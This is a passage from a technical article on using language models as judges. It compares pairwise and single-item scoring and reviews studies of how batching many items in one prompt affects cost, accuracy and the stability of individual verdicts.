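The stronger judge ranked descriptions more accurately but scored them less accurately, because it often used extreme scores. It gave 731 of the 2,046 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0. For nearly equal landings, every protocol was close to chance. Some apparent errors arose because the simulator gave no landing bonus if the engines were still firing slightly, a rule that the judges' instructions didn't mention.

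A stronger judge may tie less often. When Landesberg had five judges score responses to the same 500 prompts, recovery was 69% for GPT-5.2, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 19% for Llama 3.3 70B. A judge that already separates responses as well as GPT-5.2 has less to gain from comparing them in pairs.

### A study with no consistent winner

Counterspeech means replying to hate speech instead of removing it. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open-weight models judge such replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability. They converted each model's single-item scores into pairwise preferences, then checked whether these or the model's direct comparisons agreed more with experts.

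Across all models, prompts and qualities, the difference between the protocols was not statistically significant, but some models agreed with experts much more under one protocol than the other. For the coherence of replies to the same message, Qwen2.5 72B had a Cohen's kappa with experts of 0.35 when its single-item scores were converted into pairwise verdicts, and 0.25 when it compared replies directly (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With examples in the prompt, Mixtral 8×7B reached 0.34 with converted scores and 0.07 with direct comparisons.

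Other models couldn't benefit from scoring because they didn't distinguish between the replies. In 47 of their 48 combinations of prompt and quality, four of the 12 models gave every reply a score of 1. These models would have looked perfectly robust in a test that counted only flips.

The reference labels may have favoured scoring, because Alali and colleagues derived them from the experts' single-item scores. For coherence, about 95% of those scores were a 1 or a 2 on a five-point scale, and half the pairs of replies to the same message tied. If an expert had given two replies a 2 but would have preferred one of them side by side, a judge that picked the one the expert preferred would count as wrong.

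Agreement between judges can't show whether the single-item scores or the pairwise verdicts are right. When OLMo 2 32B compared replies for coherence, its agreement was 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.21 with the experts. The models may share a preference that the experts don't have, or the experts' scores may not reflect differences that both models detected.

### When to use each protocol

Single-item scoring suits criteria that a judge can check in one response, such as whether an answer is correct or follows a format. It is also safer when response writers can benefit from a persuasive style, as on a public leaderboard, and when two responses may be equally good. A decision with a fixed threshold, such as whether a response is safe to show, needs a score.

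Pairwise comparison works better than single-item scoring for choosing between two similar responses to the same prompt, especially when their styles are similar and the judge's scores often tie. It works less well when there may be no real difference, because the judge will usually pick a winner anyway and, as *The Coin Flip Judge?* found, may pick the other response on the next run.

An experimenter could combine the protocols by scoring every response and comparing only those that tie. For GPT-5 on Landesberg's pairs, the scores would still be 75% accurate where they differ, and the comparisons would settle many of the ties with 78.5% accuracy. But some tied pairs differ only in style, and the judge may pick a winner on that basis. Before using this method, the experimenter could test the judge on some tied pairs in which one response is slightly but definitely better, and on others in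 which one is only more assertive. If the judge picks the assertive response about as often as the better one, the ties should be left as ties.

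## Scoring many items in one prompt

To score 25 responses in a single call, an experimenter writes the instructions and rubric once, numbers the responses, and asks for all 25 scores in one answer. The code in Anthropic's developer guide *Content moderation* follows this pattern. It wraps each user's message in tags with an id, lists the categories of unsafe content once, and instructs the model to return a single JSON object.

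The program then has to match labels to items. A bare list of scores is the shortest format, but if the model skips one of 25 items, the list has 24 scores and nobody can tell which is missing. In Anthropic's example, the model is asked to return only the messages that break a rule, with their ids. This also keeps the answer short, but an unlisted message could be one the model found harmless or one it overlooked.

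*PromptPack* (Koralewski, Barlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful system for tagging advertisements. The model must copy each advertisement's id into its record, and a program discards any record whose id is missing, duplicated or out of range. The program then retries the failed items one at a time, so a few labels in the finished dataset come from single-item prompts.

Xie and Alanwar point out that, because the model writes its answer from left to right, the other texts and its own earlier scores can both affect each new score.

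AI companies also use "batch" to mean a set of separate requests submitted together. The service described in Anthropic's *Batch processing* accepts up to 100,000 requests at once and charges half price in exchange for a wait, usually of less than an hour. It handles each request independently, so sending single-item prompts this way is still single-item scoring.

### What batching saves

Suppose the instructions take S tokens, each item takes T and each answer takes O. If an input token costs p and an output token costs q, the cost per item in a batch of b items is

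p × S/b + p × T + q × O.

Only the first term shrinks as the batch grows, so batching saves most when the instructions are long and the items and answers are short. Koralewski and colleagues' instructions run to about 8,500 tokens and make up 94% of the input when each advertisement has its own prompt. Putting 20 advertisements in each prompt cut each one's share of the instructions to 425 tokens and the total cost by 89%. The time per 1,000 advertisements fell less, from 71 seconds to 28, because the model still had to write a record for each one.

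Some providers charge much less for instructions cached from an earlier call. For models with this discount, Koralewski and colleagues found that batching saved a further 52–57%.

### How accuracy changes with batch size

In its guide, Anthropic suggests batching when moderation doesn't have to happen in real time, but warns that larger batches might slightly reduce quality. The strongest evidence that the loss is small comes from Pipal and colleagues, who had eight models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation. The models labeled each tweet's relevance, whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution, its stance on a US law about platforms' liability, and its topic. Two trained research assistants had already coded the tweets, and their codes, after any disagreements were resolved, served as the reference labels. Not every tweet had a reference label for all four variables.

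Pipal and colleagues tested eight models with nine batch sizes, from 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt. The choice of model affected accuracy more than the batch size did. For six of the models, going from single tweets to batches of 100 reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and token cost by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no more than 1.1 points at any batch size. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27–36 points in batches of 250 or more and often returned answers that the program couldn't read.

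The effect of batch size differed between variables. Most models lost 5–9 points on relevance as batches grew to 1,000 tweets, but several became more accurate on topic. Pipal and colleagues suggest that seeing many tweets together may have helped the models distinguish between topics. However, only 611 tweets had a topic label, so the topic result for the largest batches comes from one or two calls.

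They also tested asking for several variables in one prompt. In batches of 25 tweets, asking for up to ten variables kept accuracy within 2.2 points of the single-variable result for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25 variables, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. When the researchers padded a four-variable prompt with background text to the same length, the models did as well as they had without the padding, so the longer prompt was not the cause of the losses.

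Pipal and colleagues argue that the error from moderate batching and stacking is smaller than the disagreement between human coders, which was 6–21% on these tweets. This comparison makes batching look better than it should, because labels that batching corrects offset labels that it gets wrong when accuracy loss is calculated, whereas disagreement between coders counts every tweet on which they differ.

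The experiment also used a single random order of the tweets and ran each condition once. It is good evidence that labels can be accurate on average in batches of up to 100 short texts, but it can't show whether a tweet would have kept its label if it had been surrounded by different tweets.

### Where performance breaks down

Longer texts are a harder test of batch scoring. Researchers writing a systematic review must screen hundreds or thousands of abstracts to find the studies that qualify. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) had four models screen 790 references from a review of stem cell treatment after a heart attack. Of these references, 93 qualified. The models screened them in batches of 1 to 790, with ten runs per batch size. The table shows *sensitivity*, the share of qualifying references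 that a model included.

| Model | Sensitivity at 100 per prompt | What happened in larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | Still 0.98 with all 790 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | No valid answer at 400 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.99 | 0.88 at 200, 0.48 at 400, no valid answer at 790 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.98 at 200, no valid answer at 790 |

The models' official token limits don't predict these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash have the same limits, but only Flash failed when given all 790 references. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also have the same limits, but when given 400 references, GPT-5 failed completely while GPT-5 mini still returned valid tables.

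The program rejected GPT-5's answers, so that failure would be easy to notice. GPT-5 mini's failure would be harder to notice because it still returned tables in the right format at 400 references per prompt. On average, though, it missed about 48 of the 93 qualifying references. Its overall accuracy was still about 87%, slightly below the 88% it would have scored by rejecting every reference. Accuracy stayed that high because most references don't qualify, and it correctly rejected 92% of those.

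Single-item prompts weren't always best. Gemini 2.5 Flash had its lowest sensitivity, 0.85, when it was given one reference at a time. The prompt may partly explain this, because it instructed the models to include any reference from the same study as one already included. The 93 qualifying references came from only 53 trials, and a model given a single reference can't tell whether others came from the same study.

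Much smaller batches can fail when each item needs a complicated answer. Larionov and Eger (2025), in *BatchGEMBA*, had models find and classify the errors in translations, then compared the resulting scores with human ones. GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores fell from 0.613 with one translation per prompt to 0.340 with two and almost zero with 16. When another model had shortened the prompt, the correlation fell only from 0.603 to 0.498 with two translations, so the wording or length of the original prompt may have contributed to the larger drop.

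These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle larger batches. No single batch size is safe for every task. There is reasonable evidence for labeling tweets in batches of 100, but not for requesting detailed error reports on long translations in batches of that size.

### Using the other items as a reference

Researchers batch items to cut costs and in the hope that a judge will score an item better when it can compare it with others, as human annotators do. *BatchEval* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two texts that people would rate 1.8 and 2.2. A judge that sees each text alone might give both a 2. If it sees them together and can use decimals, it may notice the difference and give them different scores.

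BatchEval puts ten items in each prompt. The judge first comments on all ten without giving scores, then scores them all. It repeats this for five rounds with different batches:

1. In the first round, the program assigns items to batches at random.
2. It then sorts the whole dataset by score and divides it into ten equal groups, from worst to best.
3. Each new batch takes one item from each group, so it contains the full range of quality.
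4. After five rounds, the item's final score is its average.

The mix of quality in a batch matters because a judge scoring ten good responses together may rate the weakest as bad. Range-frequency theory predicts the same of people. Yuan and colleagues compared different mixes using GPT-4 on chatbot responses. The correlation with human scores was 0.752 for mixed batches, 0.731 for random ones and 0.671 for batches of items with similar scores. Scoring items alone, with a comment before each score, gave 0.682, slightly better than the batches of similar items.

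Changing the batches between rounds also makes averaging more useful. For any set of scores for one item,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the scores.

Suppose people give a response a 3 and the judge scores it in two rounds. If it gives a 4 both times, each score has a squared error of 1, the variance is 0, and the average is off by 1. If it gives a 2 and then a 4, each score also has a squared error of 1, but the variance is 1 and the average is exactly right. A judge tends to repeat its mistakes when it gets the same prompt again, while changing the other items in the prompt may push its score in different directions. The extra variation helps only if the variance rises by more than the mean squared error of the individual scores does.

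Across four benchmarks, BatchEval's correlation with human scores averaged 6.5 points higher than the best earlier methods achieved, at 64% of the cost. Most of the evidence comes from a 2023 version of GPT-4. On a benchmark of whole dialogues, the gain over single-item scoring was 4.7 points for GPT-4 but only 1 point for the weaker GPT-3.5. Larger batches eventually made the scores worse, and a small Llama 2 model benefited only from batches of two or three.

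### Averaging over reshuffled batches

*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that doesn't depend on earlier scores. The judge rates each passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. The program shuffles the passages, splits them into batches and collects a score for each passage. It repeats this with a new shuffle each time, then averages each passage's scores.

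The table shows GPT-4o's NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) on 100 legal searches with 90 passages each. NDCG@10 is higher when the most relevant passages come near the top of the first ten.

| Passages per prompt | What changed between rounds | One score each | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 44.9% | 46.8% |
| 30 | Nothing | 43.6% | 47.1% |
| 30 | Order within each batch | 40.4% | 50.6% |
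| 30 | Order and neighbours | 43.8% | 51.3% |
| 90 | Order | 29.0% | 45.1% |

Batching didn't help when each passage was scored only once. Repeating identical batches 15 times was hardly better than repeating single-item prompts. Nearly all the advantage appeared when the order of the passages changed between rounds, and also changing which passages were batched together added little. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, since there are only four possible scores and averages over varied prompts are less likely to tie.

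Fifteen rounds with 30 passages per prompt take 45 calls per search, compared with 90 shorter calls to score every passage once on its own. Batches of 90 needed even fewer calls but worked badly, because the judges could barely distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones towards the end of the batch.

On the same legal searches, Claude Sonnet 3 did worse with batches, reaching 41.3% with reshuffled batches of 30 compared with 43.5% with 15 single-item scores per passage. But it did better with batches on both of the study's public datasets.

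### Equal accuracy, different decisions

All of these studies measure quality over a whole set of items, by accuracy, sensitivity, correlation with human scores or NDCG. These scores can stay the same even when individual labels change. Suppose a judge decides whether to flag each of ten comments, and the experimenter runs it twice with the comments in different batches. Errors are in bold.

| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
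|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| First run | Flag | **Keep** | Flag | Flag | Flag | Keep | **Flag** | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Second run | Flag | Flag | Flag | **Keep** | Flag | Keep | Keep | Keep | **Flag** | Keep |

Both runs are 80% accurate. Each flags five comments, four of the five harmful ones and one harmless one, so their sensitivity is also the same. But they disagree on comments 2, 4, 7 and 9. A researcher who only wants to know what share of comments are harmful would get the same answer from either run, but the people who wrote those four comments would get different labels depending on the run.

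Ranking measures can also miss changes in scores. NDCG@10 depends only on the order of the top passages, so it wouldn't change if every score rose by one point, although many passages might then cross a threshold. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) compared five trained models whose NDCG@10 differed by at most 0.010. When the researchers reordered the passages, the sets that scored above a threshold overlapped by 0.84 for the most stable model and 0.66 for the least stable.

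An overall score can improve while most of the changed decisions get worse. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had Llama 3.3 70B screen 2,048 studies for one review, first one at a time and then in batches of 20. Batching raised the model's F2-score, which gives extra weight to finding relevant studies, from 0.37 to 0.46. It also corrected 29 wrong decisions but made 85 correct ones wrong.

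## How far a verdict depends on the rest of the batch

When Hida and colleagues moved the 2,048 studies from single-item prompts into batches of 20, Llama 3.3 70B changed 114 of its decisions. They tried only one set of batches, so we can't tell whether a second random set would have changed the decisions again. Xie and Alanwar tested this directly by having nine models grade the same items in several random sets of batches and counting how many decisions differed.

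### Separability

A grader is *separable* if an item gets the same verdict in every batch, regardless of which other items are there, what order they come in and where the item stands among them. Anyone who batches unrelated items to save money relies on this property, but language models don't guarantee it. A model writes its verdicts from left to right, so the probability of a set of verdicts on 25 items is

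P(v1 | texts) × P(v2 | texts, v1) × … × P(v25 | texts, v1, …, v24),

where "texts" stands for all 25 items. In a separable grader, each of these factors would depend on the text of a single item. An instruction to judge each item on its own may push a model in that direction, but the rest of the prompt is still available to it.

Under the formula, a response's score can depend on the other responses in the prompt and on the scores the judge has already given. Suppose the four responses about coffee on a wool jumper share a prompt. When the judge scores the detailed method (B), C's advice to use bleach could make B look better by contrast. The 7 that the judge has just given A could also pull B's score towards 7.

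A model's design determines which items in a batch can affect the verdicts on others. *JevBench* (2026) tests typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, on requests that contain several questions. The 19 models that process each question separately passed every test of independence. OpenThai-SystemOne reads all the questions in one sequence and answers each as it reaches it, so an answer can depend on earlier questions but not later ones. Adding questions at the end never changed its earlier answers, but reordering the questions left its answers unchanged in only 13% of tests. When a request contained the same question twice, the two answers matched in 67% of tests. Bespoke-Nimble-9B answers each question from a prompt that contains all of them, and reordering the questions left its answers unchanged in only 4% of tests.

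An LLM judge that reads a whole batch of 25 texts before giving its first verdict is closer to the second design.

### The experiment

Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each. Two of them, already described, are rating social media comments for harm, where level 2 or above counts as flagged, and grading student answers, where only CORRECT counts as a pass. In the third, the model reads a Yelp review and predicts how many stars the customer gave, and the decision is whether the rating is at least four stars.

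The main experiment used five open-weight models with 4–9 billion parameters, small by current standards. Each model graded all 2,000 items alone, then in three independent random *batchings*, each dividing the items into 80 batches of 25. The models always chose the most likely token, so sampling could not change their grades.

Some decisions change after any edit to a prompt, so the researchers also measured three baselines on the same batches:

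- They renamed the item keys from c0, c1 and so on to m0, m1 and so on.
- They reworded the instruction without changing its meaning.
- They ran the same prompts one at a time instead of several together on the graphics card, which measures numerical noise.

Before the main runs, they also set a standard for calling the effect general. On each of the grading and star tasks, a new random batching had to change more decisions than the largest baseline for at least three of the five models, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be at least 2 percentage points.

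### How many decisions change

The table shows the share of decisions that changed between two random batchings, with the largest baseline in brackets. The researchers added the last four models later. These models are larger, and the researchers did not test them on the star task.

| Model | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
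| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% (3.8%) | 9.1% (2.8%) | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% (5.5%) | 10.3% (4.7%) | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% (2.6%) | 5.9% (1.8%) | – |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% (3.2%) | 10.6% (4.3%) | – |

Rebatching the items changed 11–22% of the five small models' decisions on harm and grading, compared with 4.2–8.4% for the largest baseline. Numerical noise alone changed 0.5–2.1%. Rebatching changed fewer of the larger models' decisions, 6–15%, but still at least twice as many as a trivial edit did.

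The effect met the standard on grading but not on star ratings, where putting the reviews in different batches changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions. The models changed their star rating for 16–21% of reviews, but mostly between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold, such as from 4 to 5. Reviews usually make it clear whether the customer was happy, so few are close to the threshold. Batching therefore seems to matter most when items are ambiguous.

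The instruction to judge each item separately doesn't seem to have helped much. The prompts for grading and stars included it and the prompt for harm didn't, yet grading decisions changed about as often as harm decisions.

Low confidence in single-item prompts only partly identifies the unstable items. On harm and grading, decisions that a model made with low confidence when it judged the item alone flipped between batchings 14–38% of the time, depending on the model and task, while those made with high confidence flipped 6–21% of the time. For example, Qwen3-4B had high confidence in its grade for the student answer about an organism's optimum condition when it graded the answer alone, but the grade changed in two of three batches.

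Most of the change in decisions comes with the first few items added to a prompt, so smaller batches help less than one might expect. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those made one item at a time, and with 50 items, 12–23% did.

A judge that is robust to trivial prompt edits can be less robust to batching, so testing only such edits can overstate its stability. In a separate sample of comments, renaming the keys changed 24.2% of single-item decisions for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.2% for Qwen3-4B and 1.1% for Qwen3-8B. Putting the comments in batches changed 24.0%, 12.9% and 12.8%, respectively. On the main harm sample, batching changed 12.0% of decisions for Qwen3-14B and 17.0% for Qwen3-32B, so robustness to batching did not keep improving with size.

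### Why accuracy barely registers the changes

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores separate two groups. Here, it is the probability that the judge gives a higher score to a random comment that people labelled as hate speech than to a random one that they didn't, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1.

On harm and grading, batching changed the five small models' AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. A change this small would pass most validation checks. Pipal and colleagues recommended batching because the accuracy losses they measured were also small.

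Like NDCG@10, AUROC doesn't measure a general shift in strictness. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of comments when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches, while its AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.835.

Such shifts can affect particular groups of people. In the separate sample, Gemma-4-E4B flagged 58% of comments that targeted a race when given them one at a time, but 35% when given them in batches. GLM-4-9B's rate for the same comments rose from 49% to 55%. A platform that switched to batches would therefore remove fewer of these comments with Gemma and more with GLM.

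Even without a shift, small changes in scores can flip many decisions. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a model similar to Thurstone's. Each item has a hidden score, the scores follow a bell curve, and items above a threshold get a yes. Let D be the share of the scores' variance that comes from the batch. An item's scores in two random batches then have a correlation of 1 − D. If the threshold is at the median, so that half the items get a yes, the share of decisions that flip is

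arccos(1 − D) / π,

which is close to √(2D) / π when D is small.

The flip rate is arccos(0.99)/π, or 4.5%, if the batch contributes 1% of the variance, and arccos(0.9)/π, or 14.4%, if it contributes 10%. Increasing the batch's share tenfold therefore only about triples the number of flips.

The square root appears because a flip depends on how far a score moves, which is typically one standard deviation, the square root of the variance. With D at 1%, the batch typically moves a score by 0.1 standard deviations. That is a small change for any one item, but about 8% of all items lie within 0.1 standard deviations of the median. Fewer items are at risk when the threshold is further from the median. If only 10% of items get a yes, a D of 1% flips about 2% of decisions.

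AUROC falls in proportion to D itself. Suppose a judge's AUROC would be 0.80 if its scores didn't depend on the batch. If the batch contributes 10% of the variance among items with the same label, AUROC falls only to about 0.788, although up to 14.4% of decisions can flip.

For the five small models, estimates of D ranged from 0.06 to 0.24 on harm and grading, but only from 0.005 to 0.008 on stars. The researchers estimated D from pairs of batches and used it to predict the share of items that would receive both a yes and a no across six batches. On harm and grading, the true share was 24.5–49.9%, and the predictions were off by 0.4 points on average. With fifteen batches, the predicted share was 1.8 points too low. The predictions assume that all items are equally sensitive to their neighbours, but some are probably more sensitive than others.

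### Order, slot and membership

A new random batching changes three things for each item:

- its *membership*, meaning which 24 other items share the prompt
- its *slot*, meaning its own place in the batch
- the order of the other items.

To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar also changed only some of them. The table shows the average flip rates for Qwen3-8B on harm.

| Change | Order | Slot | Membership | Decisions that flip |
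|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole batch | New | New | Same | 12.8% |
| Keep the slot, replace the neighbours | New | Same | New | 13.0% |
| New random batching | New | New | New | 14.9% |

Shuffling the batch changes the item's slot and the order of the other items but not the membership, so membership accounts for 14.9 − 12.8 = 2.1 points. Similarly, the slot accounts for 14.9 − 13.0 = 1.9 points. The remaining 10.9 points come from the order of the other items and any interaction between slot and membership. Based on a further condition in which the item stayed in its slot and only its neighbours changed places, about 10 of these points can be attributed to the order.

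Across the five small models, the order of the items accounted for 62–80% of the flipped verdicts on harm and grading, and the choice of other items in the batch accounted for 0–14%. Reordering the same 25 items therefore flips almost as many verdicts as using a completely new batch.

The order accounts for 42–69% of the variance in the hidden scores, a smaller share than it has of the flips. The slot accounts for 9–32% of the variance and membership for 1–25%. The shares of variance and flips differ because the number of flips grows roughly with the square root of the variance, so a second source of variation of the same size adds fewer flips than the first. For Granite on harm, the order contributes 56% of the variance and 73% of the flips, which is close to the square root of 0.56 (0.75).

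Early estimates of the effect of batch membership (which items are graded together) were imprecise. In a later experiment with nine orderings of every batch, membership accounted for an estimated 11–22% of the variance and had a clear effect for every model on both tasks. Averaging over different orders of the same batch can't remove this effect.

The measure of membership that the researchers chose in advance gave a larger share, 22–44%. They acknowledge that this was too high because the measure overweighted the first slot, which is unusually stable. When the other items changed places, only 4.0% of decisions in the first slot changed, compared with 9.9–11.8% in the other slots tested. With the weights corrected, the evidence for membership narrowly passes or narrowly fails the standard they had set, depending on how they estimate the effect of order.

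### Editing a batch partway through

The first slot may be stable because the model fills it before writing any other verdict. To test whether earlier verdicts affect later ones, Xie and Alanwar placed a target item in the thirteenth or last slot and stopped the model just before it judged that item. They then edited the earlier verdicts or the neighbours' texts and read the model's probabilities for the target's verdict. They used 200 targets for each task. The table shows the range across the five small models on harm and grading.

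| Edit | Target decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Use the earlier verdicts from another batch | 7–23% |
| Use the neighbours' texts from another batch | 9–26% |
| Use both from the other batch | 9–22% |
| Shuffle the model's own earlier verdicts | 5–19% |
| Lower the earlier verdicts by one level | 8–54% |
| Replace the earlier verdicts with single-item ones | 2–12% |
| Replace the neighbours' texts with dashes | 12–41% |
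| Have the model answer the target first | 6–22% |

Both the texts and the earlier verdicts affect later decisions. The values of those verdicts matter too, since lowering them by one level changed more than half of Granite's decisions on student answers.

In seven of the ten combinations of model and task, swapping both the texts and the verdicts changed fewer decisions than swapping either one alone. This is probably because swapping only one leaves verdicts that don't match the texts. A model might be shown an insulting comment with a verdict of 0, which would rarely happen in a normal batch. Where the mismatched versions differed most clearly from the natural ones, they nearly always left the model less certain about the target. Some of the 7–23% of decisions changed by swapping verdicts may therefore be due to the mismatch. The smaller effect of inserting single-item verdicts, which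 usually fit the texts, supports this explanation.

Earlier verdicts may also matter when a batch contains several criteria for one response. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports that the small judge Qwen2.5-3B was more likely to say that a response met a criterion when the criteria were judged together, and that the size of this increase depended on the criterion's position in the list. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed less.

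### Screening studies for a review

The screening experiment by Hida and colleagues covered 6,642 studies from five software engineering reviews. Moving from single-item prompts to batches of 20 changed an average of 16.0% of Llama 3.3 70B's decisions (5.6–26.7%, depending on the review) and 5.7% of GPT-5-mini's (1.3–14.0%).

The table shows the net change in the share of studies that each model included.

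| Studies that belong in the review | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 points | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

Llama included more studies when few of them belonged in the review and far fewer when about half did. In a review where about half belonged, about 80 of 300 decisions changed, all but two or so from include to exclude. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model moves towards including a moderate share of each batch. Range-frequency theory would predict something similar in people, because the best of 20 poor candidates still ranks first. When only 2.9% of studies qualify, more than half of random batches of 20 contain no qualifying study, so a judge that tends to include at least one study per batch will often include one that doesn't belong.

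This explanation is plausible, but only one review had a balanced mix, and GPT-5-mini shows the pattern much less clearly. If the explanation is right, telling the model how many studies to expect should help. But adding a sentence with the true share to the prompt changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions in batches.

That result also suggests that random variation between runs was small. But the flip rates can't be compared directly with those between two random batchings, because they measure the difference between single-item prompts and one set of batches. They therefore include any general shift towards strictness or leniency. For Llama, that shift was most of the effect in at least two of the reviews.

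### Judging search results together

The verdicts of a judge that writes out its reasoning also depend on the batch. In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about a group of documents, then pick out those relevant to a search query. For each query, they tested one relevant document in 30 batches in three ways: repeating an identical batch, shuffling the same documents, or also replacing the other documents.

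They report the variance of the yes-or-no judgment for each query. If the model picks a document with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p). Doubling it gives an approximate flip rate, the chance that two judgments of the same document differ.

| What changed between trials | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 12% |
| Order | 15% | 21% |
| Order and the other documents | 17% | 23% |

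The model chose its words with some randomness, so its decisions often changed even when the prompt didn't. In batches of 10, reordering the items raised the rate of changed decisions by about 8 points, and replacing the other items raised it by only 2 more, so order mattered more than membership here too. The share of trials in which the model found the relevant document stayed between 26% and 28% throughout, so an average would again have hidden the changes.

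### Which verdict is right?

Xie and Alanwar warn against treating the single-item verdict as correct and every departure from it as an error. They looked at items whose majority verdict across fifteen random batches differed from the single-item verdict. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict matched the human label for more than half of these items, and in one combination it matched for 83% of them.

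Part of the disagreement arises because a model is stricter or more lenient in batches than on single items. The researchers removed this effect by adjusting the threshold until batches gave as many yeses as single-item prompts. The single-item decision then differed from the majority of the batches for 10.4% of items, about as often as a typical batch differed from the majority of the others (11.0%).

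Batching improved the larger models' AUROC on harm by 0.011–0.057. When these models rated comments one at a time, they gave 36–52% of them a 3, which produced many ties. They used the scale more evenly in batches. Most of batching's advantage disappeared with expected scores, which rarely tie.

The flips are still harmful, because when a yes-or-no decision flips, one of the two answers must disagree with the label. If 15% of decisions flip between two batchings, the error rate averaged over the two is at least 7.5%. Single-item grading has the advantage that a student's mark, even if wrong, doesn't depend on whose answers were in the same prompt.

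Sometimes the other items contain information that the judge should use. Huang and colleagues give the example of a search about the role of sea otters in kelp forests. One passage says that sea urchins can destroy these forests if no predator controls them, but doesn't mention otters. Its relevance is much clearer beside a passage explaining that otters eat sea urchins. They therefore define a document's relevance as its average relevance over many possible batches. This makes sense for documents that a reader will use together, but not for grading students' answers, because one student's answer has no bearing on whether another's is correct.

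### Tests on stronger models

Xie and Alanwar's main experiment tested open-weight models but no leading commercial judges. It covered only three tasks, all in English, and used one prompt template with a single reworded version. The models answered without reasoning first, and the four larger ones took part in only some of the tests.

The researchers report an earlier test of a closed moderation model, Jev 1.13, on two sets of Chinese comments. Putting 16 comments in each request changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions, compared with 1.7% and 1.5% when the same batches ran twice. The model returns probabilities instead of writing its verdicts one after another, so the effect must have come from the other comments and not from earlier verdicts.

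Commercial language models also vary in strictness from batch to batch. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject 30 research proposals. Each judge saw all 30 as a single batch, in 200 random orders. All three were noticeably stricter in some batches than in others, even after the analysis accounted for the influence of the preceding verdicts.

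If GPT-5.4-mini accepts a proposal half the time in an average batch, it would accept it about 75% of the time in a batch one standard deviation more lenient than average, and about 25% of the time in a batch one standard deviation stricter. For the other two judges, the figures are about 66% and 34%. Every batch contained the same proposals, so the difference must come from their order or from randomness in the judges' answers. This comparison doesn't separate the two.

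In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5.4, labelled tweets under several task designs, some of which presented the tweets in batches. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the median agreement was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same design and 0.76 between different designs. The 0.76 reflects other changes besides batching, such as asking the model how confident it is, so it doesn't show how much batching contributed.

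There is therefore little evidence about the strongest judges, but a developer can test any judge without human labels. The developer runs the same items twice in different random batches, then reruns the first set of batches with the keys renamed. With 500 items and an observed flip rate of 12%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, or slightly more because items in the same batch can change together. That is precise enough to distinguish a judge like Granite, which changed 22% of its grading decisions, from one like Gemma-4-31B, which changed 6%.

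## How earlier scores and verdicts pull later ones

If a judge has just given a 2 to the response that recommends bleach (C), contrast would raise the score for the response that only asks about the jumper's colour (D), while assimilation would keep it close to 2. A flip rate counts changes in both directions, so we can't use it to distinguish the two effects.

Contrast makes it harder for a response that follows good ones to pass a threshold, while assimilation makes it easier and also lets one mistaken score affect the next. Researchers have tested LLM judges by showing them other items in a batch, verdicts from earlier in a conversation, or a stated score for an earlier version of the same item, and the results appear to conflict.

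### Good passages lower the scores of later ones

People tend to rate documents higher after seeing irrelevant ones. Researchers call this *threshold priming*, because the earlier documents seem to set the standard for the later ones. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether language models do the same, using pairs of batches that ended in the same four or eight passages. People had scored all of these final passages 2 for relevance, on a scale from 0 to 3. One batch in each pair began with passages scored 3, and the other began with passages scored 0.

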